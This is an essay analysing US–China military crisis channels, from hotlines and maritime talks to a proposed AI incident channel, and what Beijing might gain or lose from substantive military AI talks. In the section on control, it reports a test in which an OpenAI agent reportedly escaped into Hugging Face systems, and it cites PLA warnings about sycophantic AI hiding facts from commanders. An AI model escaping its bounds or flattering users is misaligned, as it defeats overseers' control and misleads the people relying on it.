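At a seminar in Beijing several years later, Blair heard that the navy, the army, the Party, the provincial government and others had sent five reports of the collision from Hainan to the capital, and that no two agreed. Chinese participants confirmed that officials hadn't worked out what to do. Their silence had looked hostile from Washington, but much of it seems to have come from confusion.

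The United States and China agreed to set up a military hotline in 2008. To use it, one government asks the other for a call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy, said of the hotline, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials from the two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later.

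David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered when Americans called to test the line or offer holiday greetings. When Americans raised sensitive subjects, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened.

The refusal in 2023 was deliberate. On 4 February, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Austin asked to speak to Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, who declined. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* noted that China's defence ministry confirmed this and said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Washington had also shown displeasure that week by cancelling a visit to Beijing by Antony Blinken, the secretary of state.

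Analysts disagree about how far this can be fixed. Some American officials think Beijing opens and closes channels to send a message, and Chinese leaders suspect that Americans want a hotline to escape the consequences of their own provocations. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, blames the PLA's command structure, arguing that another hotline would not help because officers are afraid to speak without the Party's permission. This explanation fits Sedney's experience well, but it fits the 2023 refusal less well, because the defence minister had time to get permission and the ministry defended the decision.

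Either way, the hotline would be nearly useless in Allen's false-alarm scenario, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries and the agreement allows two days to return a call. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 will have the same weakness unless officials on both sides have standing permission to answer. Sedney's account also suggests that a successful test of the new channel would be weak evidence that it would work in a crisis, since Chinese staff answered test calls on the old one.

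### Suspensions over Taiwan

Both governments have broken off military contacts. Washington suspended them in 1989, after the Chinese army's crackdown around Tiananmen Square, and resumed them in 1993 (Kan, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, 2010). Beijing's suspensions have mostly concerned Taiwan, the self-governing island that it claims and that Washington arms. The Chinese military suspended exchanges in October 2008. It blamed American "obstacles", including arms sales to Taiwan and the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009).

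The longest recent freeze began in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China cancelled the annual defence policy talks and the maritime meetings, which Axios' *Scoop* (2023) lists among the lost channels, and calls between regional commanders stopped. The maritime meetings were suspended during much of the surge in risky intercepts, when they might have been most useful. Some analysts doubt that Beijing sees the meetings as useful, because it regards crisis mechanisms as a way to constrain China.

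At the November 2023 summit the two leaders agreed to restore all these channels "on the basis of equality and respect", according to a defence ministry spokesman quoted in South China Morning Post's *China confirms it is working with US to restore military communication channels*. The two militaries' most senior officers spoke in late December. Defence policy talks followed in January 2024 and maritime talks in April. In September 2024 General Wu Yanan, who commanded PLA forces around the South China Sea, attended a conference in Hawaii, the first such visit in more than two years, according to Wong's *PLA sends South China Sea commander to US for first time*.

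On 6 November 2023, nine days before the Biden-Xi summit, US and Chinese diplomats met in Washington for the two countries' first official nuclear arms control talks in almost five years. The US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department led the delegations. The Americans asked for more openness about China's growing arsenal and proposed practical steps to reduce risks, but afterwards said they had received little response. In July 2024, before a second round had taken place, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

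General Wu flew to Hawaii two months after that announcement, so Beijing had cut off the nuclear talks but not the military ones. In November, Xi also accepted the sentence on human control of nuclear decisions. Arms sales to Taiwan evidently do not stop every kind of contact. Beijing may have ended the nuclear talks because it had the least to lose by doing so. They concerned a secret that China was keen to keep, while the maritime talks covered American patrols, which it wanted to discuss.

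Talks on military AI could resemble either the nuclear or the maritime talks, depending on the subject. A discussion of how the PLA tests targeting software would be like the nuclear talks, because China would give up information and get little it had asked for. A discussion of how drones should behave when they meet the other side's ships would be more like the maritime talks.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

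China made its most striking concession after the United States threatened sanctions. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers. At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington for a state visit, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Party's head of domestic security, to negotiate.

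On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such hacking. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so both could continue to break into each other's government and military networks. This was an easy promise for the United States, which said it already did not steal secrets for American companies.

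Hacking of companies did fall. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It counted 60 network break-ins by them in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But in FireEye's figures the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The company suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the PLA, his campaign against corruption, public exposure of the hackers and the American indictments. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding, in which case break-ins fell by less than FireEye measured.

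The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the United States was already imposing tariffs on China in a trade war, so the threat that had helped produce the pledge had lost much of its force, and Beijing had less to gain by honoring it.

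The threat of sanctions explains the timing of the promise fairly well, but it explains the fall in hacking less well because much of the fall came before the threat. Such a threat would also be harder to repeat with military AI. Private security companies could count break-ins on their customers' networks, but nobody outside the PLA can count how often its software misidentifies a radar signal.

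### The crisis working group and AI

If PLA officers wanted to discuss AI accidents with the Pentagon, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group would be a natural place. The group first met by video in October 2020. China sent people from the Central Military Commission's joint staff and the command responsible for the South China Sea (Defense-Aerospace, 2020), both of which help run its forces. The two sides agreed that they needed ways to communicate quickly in a crisis, but in February 2023 Chinese Defense Minister Wei Fenghe still declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

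The group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* called this the first meeting of a new group, but the Chinese defence ministry counted it as the fourth, which fits a group that began in 2020. Cynthia Carras, who had attended the Xiangshan Forum in September, led the American side, and a colonel from the Commission's international cooperation office led the Chinese side.

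There is no sign that AI was on the agenda. Neither the Chinese summary nor the Pentagon's statement mentions it, and the Pentagon's refers only to practical communication measures, additional channels and ways to talk quickly in a crisis. Both are short, and an officer could have brought AI up without either side reporting it. But the presidents were about to meet in Shenzhen and both governments were advertising their new AI dialogue, so a military discussion of AI would have been welcome news. Since neither side reported one, they probably did not discuss AI or did not get far.

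Beijing had usually been the more reluctant side, but Washington was slower to complete the memorandum on crisis communication that Beijing had announced in September. American statements after Xi's visit did not mention it. In mid-November, unnamed sources told the *South China Morning Post* that Beijing seemed keen to finish the text. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department could not agree on how much it should cover, according to World Journal's *防台海擦槍走火？美中研擬軍事危機協議 傳1原因進展緩慢*. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that it was still unfinished at the start of December.

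This account relies on anonymous sources, and a government can want a memorandum because signing one looks good. Even so, the account fits badly with the idea that China only wants to be seen asking for talks, and with what American officials say in public. In July a senior Pentagon official, Smith, told Chinese diplomats and officers that Washington wanted military communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics" (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*).

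A Chinese analyst quoted by World Journal thought the existing channels could deal with a near-collision but were too low-level to handle a serious crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons. A false alarm caused by AI could easily be that serious.

### How much six cases can prove

The table compares the channels.

| Channel | Pressure on Beijing | Scope | PLA took part? | Survived a crisis? | Effect on conduct |
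| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maritime agreement, 1998 | None obvious | Safety at sea and in the air | Yes | Suspended 2022, back in 2024 | None visible in 2001 |
| Military hotline, 2008 | Long American lobbying | Calls between senior officials | Yes | Line kept, calls refused or delayed | Little |
| Rules of behaviour, 2014 | Near-miss before a summit | Encounters between ships and aircraft | Yes | Rules kept, reviews stopped for 20 months | Did not prevent the 2021–23 surge |
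| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Threat of sanctions before a summit | Commercial theft only | Not in the lead | Broken by 2018, according to Washington | Hacking fell, cause disputed |
| Nuclear talks, 2023 | Summit nine days later | Arsenals and nuclear risk | Diplomats led | No, ended after one round | None visible |
| Crisis working group, 2020 | None obvious | Crisis communication | Yes | Call refused in 2023, group met again later | Unknown |

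The clearest pattern is that most of the newer agreements came shortly before or during a meeting of the two presidents. Governments save announcements for summits, so a summit could affect only the timing of a deal that was coming anyway. Still, the pattern suggests that PLA officers become more available when Xi wants better relations, which is also when the risky intercepts stopped.

The PLA has taken part most steadily in talks about ships and aircraft, which often encounter each other. The maritime meetings resumed after the freeze, while the nuclear talks have not had a second round. This is some evidence that talks on a narrow, practical subject have a better chance than talks on a broad one. But the maritime talks also give Beijing a place to complain about American patrols, and the table can't show whether that matters more than the narrow subject.

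No channel has proved dependable in a crisis over Taiwan or a clash between the two forces. July 2024 was a partial exception, when Beijing suspended one set of talks in response to US arms sales to Taiwan but let others continue. Trade disputes have done less damage, and the two countries' maritime officers kept meeting through them in 2025.

The conclusion that talks don't change behaviour is even weaker. Conduct improved after the 2001 collision and the 2023 summit, and in both cases a decision by Chinese leaders explains the change better than any meeting of specialists. But talks may also have prevented accidents without anyone knowing. If an officer learned at a meeting in Hawaii why a manoeuvre had frightened the other crew and stopped doing it, the Pentagon would have no incident to record.

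These six cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. The 2014 rules and the maritime meetings belong to the same arrangement, and one visit to Taiwan disrupted several channels at once. The list also leaves out proposals that Beijing rejected at the start, as it did with AI, so it makes China look more willing to talk than it was. Nearly all the evidence about conduct comes from American officials and companies. In 2001 China had a different leader and a much weaker military, so that case is a doubtful guide to what Xi would do now.

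PLA officers have repeatedly attended detailed talks that brought China little publicity, so the PLA is not opposed to discussing military risk as such. This counts against the simplest version of the sceptical argument. Whether the PLA would attend similar talks on AI depends on how valuable it thinks they would be, and the earlier talks about ships and aircraft are only a rough guide to that.

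## What could Beijing gain from substantive talks?

The maritime talks at least let PLA officers complain about American patrols. Beijing would have reason to send officers to talks on military AI only if the talks offered something it could not get by calling for them or by sending officials with no authority over the armed forces.

Chinese writers have named many possible gains, but many of them write for foreign readers. Zhou Bo published his appeal for rules in the *New York Times*. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a digest from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, have set out their ideas for the talks in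 English. They may all be trying to persuade Washington as much as to describe what Beijing wants. PLA newspapers and Chinese engineering journals are better evidence of what worries the military because their readers are mostly Chinese, although nothing appears in PLA Daily without official approval.

### Fewer accidents

In a crisis, the PLA may not be able to tell whether an American drone is attacking or has malfunctioned. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, proposed a channel for this problem in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026). Officials on the line would establish only whether an AI anomaly was real, whether it was spreading and whether somebody had faked it, not who was to blame. Each side would share when the anomaly happened, what it affected, how sure that side was of the source, any signs of deception and its efforts to contain the problem.

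If an American underwater drone lost its navigation and headed for a Chinese submarine base, an American officer could call to report that the navy had lost contact at four in the morning and that only one vehicle had failed. The PLA couldn't be sure this was true, but it would have a reason to wait, and it could check part of the report with its own sensors. The call would be nearly useless if it went to a trade official in Beijing who then had to find an admiral.

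Some Chinese specialists worry about such accidents. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry researchers 16 and civilian academics 12. Most of the writers he cites thought the new technologies could make crises less stable, for instance by encouraging pre-emptive strikes. Some warned against using AI in nuclear command or early warning because people can't explain its conclusions well enough, a concern close to Allen's false alarm. Bresnick selected articles about obstacles, so his sample probably overstates how worried Chinese specialists are.

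*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a later study for the American research organisation RAND, found much less concern about escalation in more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. PLA authors wrote about scarce data, false outputs, enemy deception and officers who don't understand AI, but little about escalation or AI acting beyond human control. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology did warn that autonomous weapons could make war more likely. However, they meant that a "hegemonic country" would find it easier to intervene abroad, a problem an incident hotline would not address.

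Wang and colleagues could not tell why the subject was missing. The PLA may discuss it only in classified journals or leave it to civilians. The researchers' choice of journals may also matter, since most of the 16 have titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and an engineer writing for them has little reason to discuss how wars start. Still, there is much more public evidence that the PLA worries about AI failing in battle than that it worries about AI starting a war. The first worry is a reason to improve the software, but it gives the PLA much less reason to talk to the Americans than fear of an accidental war would.

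Civilian scholars make the connection more readily, including when they write for Chinese readers. In a Chinese journal article on American AI weapons and strategic stability, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argued that these weapons could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike or cause a crisis to escalate. They recommended that China build up its own AI-enabled forces and also look for more areas of cooperation with the United States. Their article is harder to dismiss as public relations than an English-language essay would be. Qi describes one way a pre-emptive strike could happen. AI could help the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, and the weaker side might then feel it had to use them or lose them. China has the smaller arsenal, so it would presumably be the side that feared losing its forces.

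Sun Chenghao generally supports cooperation but is more cautious about military talks. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, he advised both governments to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle on nuclear weapons. He also proposes dividing nuclear operations into steps, identifying where AI is dangerous and agreeing on red lines, because he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. This work would be substantive if serving officers did it, but he expects scholars and retired officers to do much of it at first. If one of China's better-known advocates of AI cooperation thinks it is too early for military talks, the PLA probably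 isn't eager for them.

### Control over commanders and machines

The Party needs military AI to obey commanders and commanders to obey the Party. PLA newspapers often write about the first need. At the end of 2024 a writer in PLA Daily insisted that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", as quoted in The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). In 2026 a writer in the newspaper called sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat" because a model that agrees with a commander's mistake can hide the facts that would have corrected it, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

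In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched PLA Daily for key phrases and counted the articles that gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share insisting on human command grew only from about one in 21 to one in 16. These articles used the language of battlefield responsibility more than 20 times as often as the language of Party control. Lim warns against reading too much into that ratio, because the PLA does not treat professional duty and obedience to the Party as separate.

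The worry about commanders is more recent and more awkward. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the PLA's most senior officers. Only Xi and one career disciplinary officer remain on the Central Military Commission. Other analysts think Chinese leaders may want AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim doubts this would work. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear may exaggerate how ready their units are, and software that uses those reports would repeat the exaggerations. The Commission's own disciplinary rules warn against "false war-preparedness", but Lim found no article in PLA Daily that connected the purges to bad data for AI.

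American officials can't help with any of this. They have no way to make Chinese officers report honestly, and Beijing would hardly ask them to check whether a Chinese model is loyal to the Party. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about "politically reliable" AI, perhaps because the PLA assumes its systems are already politically reliable. Talks on human control mostly involve asking Beijing to promise what it wants anyway. This may help explain why Xi could accept the Lima sentence, since a Party that insists on commanding the armed forces has strong reason to keep machines from making nuclear decisions.

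Chinese officials also talk about loss of control in the wider sense of advanced AI escaping human direction. Zheng Nanning, who briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned in 2025 that self-improving AI could cause this, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At Davos that year, one of China's seven top officials warned against unrestrained AI competition (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). But a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). When American technology leaders urged slower AI development in 2026 for safety reasons, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed this as "fear-mongering" (The Business Times, *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*).

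Chinese leaders have mentioned the danger in major speeches and seem to take it seriously, though perhaps not enough to accept limits. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives an example of why they might want help. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain it. Governments would need to exchange substantive information to handle a worse case, but AI companies and civilian regulators would supply most of it.

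### A closer look at American practice

Most of the defence specialists Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI. They complained that China lacked combat data because it had not fought a war in more than four decades, that exercises were a poor substitute, and that the PLA's testing standards were weak. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy noted that some of the PLA's data was still on paper. The US military has since used AI in two campaigns, so even a short conversation with the people who test its systems would be very useful to the PLA.

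Much of this is available without talks. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in a Chinese journal article on AI in American military strategy, urged China to follow changes in that strategy closely, and they could base their account on Washington's published strategy documents. Several of Bresnick's authors summarised American tests from public reports. Allen makes this point about published information, and it holds for general principles but not for questions that no published document answers, such as what result would make the Pentagon withdraw a system, or how American commanders would react to a Chinese drone that behaved strangely.

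Even a delegation with nothing to offer can learn something. Engagement "provides intelligence, reveals intentions", Mahoney (2026) wrote in *The Art of Strategic Engagement*, an article in Beijing Review, a state magazine for foreign readers. Engagement also lets China look for divisions among American politicians and between Washington and its allies. Diplomats can do this well, but they are unlikely to learn the details of American testing, because the Pentagon has little reason to explain its testing to people who can't explain the PLA's.

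Chinese experts expect to give something in return for information of that kind. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views are in Concordia AI's digest, wants the two sides to exchange methods for reporting incidents, evaluating models and attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into procedures that the United States defined alone. Her examples are mainly civilian, but the PLA would probably ask for the same terms.

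### Terrorists and criminals

Xiao calls misuse by non-state groups the most promising first subject for the official dialogue. The two governments could agree on types of infrastructure that deserve protection from AI-enabled attack and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. They could also make their tools for identifying AI-generated content compatible. Bessent gave the same priority to non-state groups in May.

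There is some Chinese evidence for the shared concern. The Chinese writers Bresnick reviewed worried that AI-enabled equipment would spread to terrorists. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested Chinese coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. China's 2025 white paper on arms control warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses, although Concordia AI noted that the government did not discuss other ways AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction. But PLA writers paid little attention to the spread of such weapons in the articles Wang and colleagues reviewed.

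This gain depends on officials from both countries sharing warnings about attacks, comparing safeguards and pressing companies to fix them, because a public statement would not stop a criminal from obtaining a dangerous model. Beijing might dislike strict limits, which could hurt Chinese companies that release capable models for anyone to download. Cai warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and cloud services. Police, regulators and companies would also do most of the work, so this gain gives Beijing a reason to hold a serious AI dialogue but little reason to include the PLA.

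### Standing as an equal

Washington treats China as a peer in AI almost every time the two sides meet. In New York in September, Bessent called the two countries "the number one and the number two AI powers in the world". In Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another leader, and Trump hugged him. James Chen, of Tamkang University in Taiwan, said Trump had "elevated Xi's international stature to unprecedented heights" (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Another Taiwanese scholar, Kuo Yu-jen, thought the summits had achieved Beijing's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)).

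Scholars in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, may be quick to see manipulation, but Mahoney made much the same point approvingly in a Chinese state magazine. He argued that China gains standing with developing countries when it looks reasonable and open to dialogue while Washington "appears simultaneously aggressive and supplicant". This is the reputational benefit central to Allen's argument, with some extra prestige because the other party is the United States.

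Too much equality with Washington could also embarrass Beijing. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign-policy think tank, argued in May that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective AI governance. Sun Chenghao was careful to say that cooperation wouldn't create a "G2", meaning a world run by two powers. Cai wants developing countries included. Beijing would probably most like a meeting that shows it to be Washington's equal without appearing to settle other countries' affairs. A cordial summit with few details suits that aim well.

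A standing military dialogue could in principle bring China a more serious kind of recognition. Qi wants the two countries to treat military AI as a core subject "on a par with nuclear weapons", and takes the hotlines and agreements between Washington and Moscow as a model. But Beijing's nuclear talks with the United States offered the same kind of recognition, and Beijing suspended them after one round. It doesn't seem to value that status enough to give up much for it.

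### Chips and calmer relations

Of everything in this list, Beijing most clearly wants access to American chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, as saying that "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and calling Trump "Xi's best option" for doing so.

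Good relations with Trump have brought Beijing some relief, though not much on chips. The tariff truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and one analyst told CNA that the two sides would not have extended it without talking. Trump also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group listed an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains, but the November restrictions took effect on the day the presidents met. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the summit would not change Washington's basic decision to compete with China.

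It is hard to see how PLA officers could improve this by discussing AI accidents. Greer kept export controls out of the AI discussion in September, and the Pentagon cares about the chips for the same reason it cares about the talks. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and concluded that looser controls would help it develop AI for command and targeting. If Washington ever offered chips in return for military transparency, Beijing would have a strong new reason to engage. Without that offer, Beijing can get whatever goodwill is available through good relations between Xi and Trump.

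Xiao asks only that neither government impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington imposed such measures just before a dialogue in November, but Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI safety, so Beijing apparently does not make its participation depend on chips. This shows only that Beijing is willing to meet. *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, includes the recollection that Beijing at first gave Americans "the cold shoulder" on AI talks, then "gradually realized there was no major downside" to putting AI on the agenda. Beijing could have reached that conclusion without expecting the talks to achieve anything.

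### No published agenda

Xiao has made the clearest Chinese criticism of Beijing's approach. In an English article published on her centre's website on 3 September, she wrote that Beijing had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives" for the renewed dialogue. As a result, she argued, the United States was shaping much of the international narrative and many of the proposed topics. She also criticised Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls.

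Beijing did not fill the gap after the New York talks later that month or after Shenzhen. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which could refer to almost any safety measure.

Beijing may be keeping its aims secret so it can bargain better, or its ministries and the PLA may not have agreed on any. Even so, if Beijing mainly wanted fewer accidents, it could have published something like Qi's short list of facts to exchange, which would reveal nothing about Chinese forces. It has not, which is modest evidence that it values the meetings more than what they might produce. Washington has at least proposed the incident channel, though its public agenda also includes little on military accidents.

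### What a meeting without the PLA can't deliver

Beijing would find it very hard to reduce accidents without involving the PLA. It would probably also need the PLA to learn the details of American testing, because the Pentagon would want something in return. Keeping dangerous models from criminals takes real work too, but civilians can do it. Prestige, calmer relations and any indirect help with chips come mostly from summits.

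This pattern changes the result of the earlier worked example, where calling for talks while avoiding them had a payoff of 3, attending without engaging 2.5, and engaging 2. Suppose that prestige and calmer relations add 2 to the payoff of any official meeting, whoever attends. Attending without engaging then has a payoff of 4.5 and engaging 4, while avoiding talks stays at 3. Beijing should therefore attend without sending the PLA, which is roughly what it has done since September. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why friendlier summits needn't lead to military talks.

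Avoiding accidents is worth 4 in the example, and engaging becomes the best choice only if that value rises above 4.5. A fairly small change in how dangerous the PLA thinks AI accidents are could therefore be enough. Chinese scholars who write about escalation are trying to bring about that change, and a frightening accident might do it faster. But if the PLA thinks exposure would harm it much more than the example assumes, better arguments about accidents won't be enough.

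## What would substantive talks cost Beijing?

In the worked example, a single loss called exposure, set at 5, stood for everything Beijing would lose by engaging. Chinese officials and scholars give several other reasons for holding back. Some would apply whenever PLA officers met with Americans, and others only if those officers described their systems or accepted limits on them.

### Secrecy protects the weaker side

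*Strategic Transparency* (Teng, 2012), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, argued that China could not accept Western standards of military openness because a strong military frightens its rivals by showing its weapons, while a weaker one shows them where to strike. Teng Jianqun, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, illustrated the point with an episode from a classic Chinese novel, in which the defender of an empty fortress convinces a much stronger enemy that the fortress is full of traps.

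China has long treated its nuclear weapons this way. After its first test in 1964, it promised never to use them first, and it still publishes that promise but not how many warheads it has. Teng thought the promise made the number unimportant. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office likewise called openness about "intentions and policies" the most useful kind at present. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought detailed disclosure had never been likely.

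The PLA has even more reason to be secretive about AI than about the number of its warheads. An enemy who learns how a targeting program fails can try to cause the failure, while a warhead count gives it no way to eliminate the warheads. If a PLA officer told the Americans that the navy had withdrawn a program because it mistook fishing boats for warships in heavy rain, American planners would know which conditions to exploit and what sort of decoy to build. Command arrangements are just as sensitive. If the Pentagon knew which officers must approve a machine's recommendation, it would know whom to cut off from the network.

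Even talking about testing standards could embarrass Beijing. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, suggested that the PLA preferred parades to realistic public tests partly because a failed test would weaken deterrence and damage its image. Many of the Chinese defence specialists Bresnick studied complained about China's testing standards and data, so Beijing may have little to show in such talks.

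The empty fortress bluff works only if the enemy withdraws. If Americans can't see what Chinese military AI systems do, they may assume the worst and arm against it. This has already happened to some extent with nuclear weapons. By American estimates, China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 in 2025, and China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) links the secrecy around this growth to rising anxiety in other countries and the risk of an arms race.

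China also sometimes sets secrecy aside. By its own count, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, including 508 at civilian factories. In September 2024 it told several governments in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific. These are limited precedents for talks on military AI, because chemical inspectors look for weapons that every member has promised to give up, and a launch notice reveals little that satellites would miss. But Beijing evidently can accept some exposure when a rule applies to everyone or when surprise would be dangerous.

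### Safer patrols, and more of them

American officials often call hotlines and rules for encounters "guardrails". Many Chinese officials think these would mainly protect American forces that shouldn't be near China. In June 2023 a Chinese warship crossed the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait (PBS, *China defends its actions in warship incident involving U.S., Canada*, 2023). The next day Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign forces to stay away. "Watch out for your own territorial waters and airspace," he said (Michigan Public, 2023).

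Qin Gang, then foreign minister, had made a broader version of the argument that March. If the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, he said, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing" (The Washington Times, 2023). Even Zhou Bo, who has called for rules on AI, complained that Americans want China to "ensure their so-called 'security' when they challenge China". David Santoro, head of the Pacific Forum, a Honolulu think tank, quoted him in Asia Times. According to Santoro, Chinese delegates argued at the maritime consultations in late 2021 that more rules would not help and that American forces should leave the waters inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.

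Rules that make encounters safer could lead the United States to fly more patrols near China. Suppose, with invented figures, that each American patrol has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious collision and that Washington will tolerate one collision every two years. It can then fly 500 patrols a year. If new rules halve the danger of each flight, it can fly 1,000. China would have twice as many American patrols near its coast and just as many collisions.

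Talks on AI accidents could have the same effect. Under Qi's proposed channel for reporting anomalies, an American officer might call to say that an underwater drone heading for a Chinese submarine base had lost its way. A suspicious Chinese admiral would notice that such calls make it safer for the United States to send drones near the base, and that an American officer could make one even when the drone was working properly. The channel would also help the United States more than China, since Chinese drones seldom approach American naval bases.

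However, little evidence suggests that danger keeps American forces away. American crews kept flying near China throughout the surge in risky intercepts between 2021 and 2023. The United States might have flown more patrols if they had been safer, but that is hard to check from outside the Pentagon. If the number of American patrols depends mainly on what Washington wants to show its allies, Beijing would lose very little from safer encounters.

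Beijing also uses guardrails when they suit it. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* cites the hotlines between Chinese and Indian forces on their disputed border. According to Santoro, Chinese officials used channels to the United States at the end of 2020 because they feared that Trump might create a crisis over Taiwan to help his re-election. International Crisis Group argues that such channels can't guarantee restraint but do reduce the odds of a war that neither government wants.

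Santoro found that Chinese strategists are fairly confident they can control a military crisis unless it becomes nuclear. This makes the false alarm Allen describes a better subject for talks than drones near the coast. If Chinese warning software mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, the PLA gains nothing from the resulting fear, and discussing the problem doesn't make American patrols any safer.

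### An American lead fixed in place

The side that is behind in a technology race has reason to distrust proposals for restraint, because a rule that stops both sides keeps the leader ahead. Trump encouraged this suspicion in September 2026, when he told reporters after Xi's visit, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," according to CBS News, and said the United States would keep it that way. He also accused others of calling for brakes because America was ahead. Both capitals can therefore see a call for restraint as an attempt to hold them back.

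China's nuclear diplomacy reflects the same concern. When Washington wanted China to join disarmament talks with Russia, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the idea "unfair, irrational and impossible" because China's forces were on a completely different level from theirs (Sputnik's *China Rejects US Nuclear Talks Demand as Unfair & Unfeasible* (2026)). She repeated the objection in October. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* reported it alongside SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 of about 620 warheads for China, 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. In *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, Shen told governments in Geneva that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts before others join.

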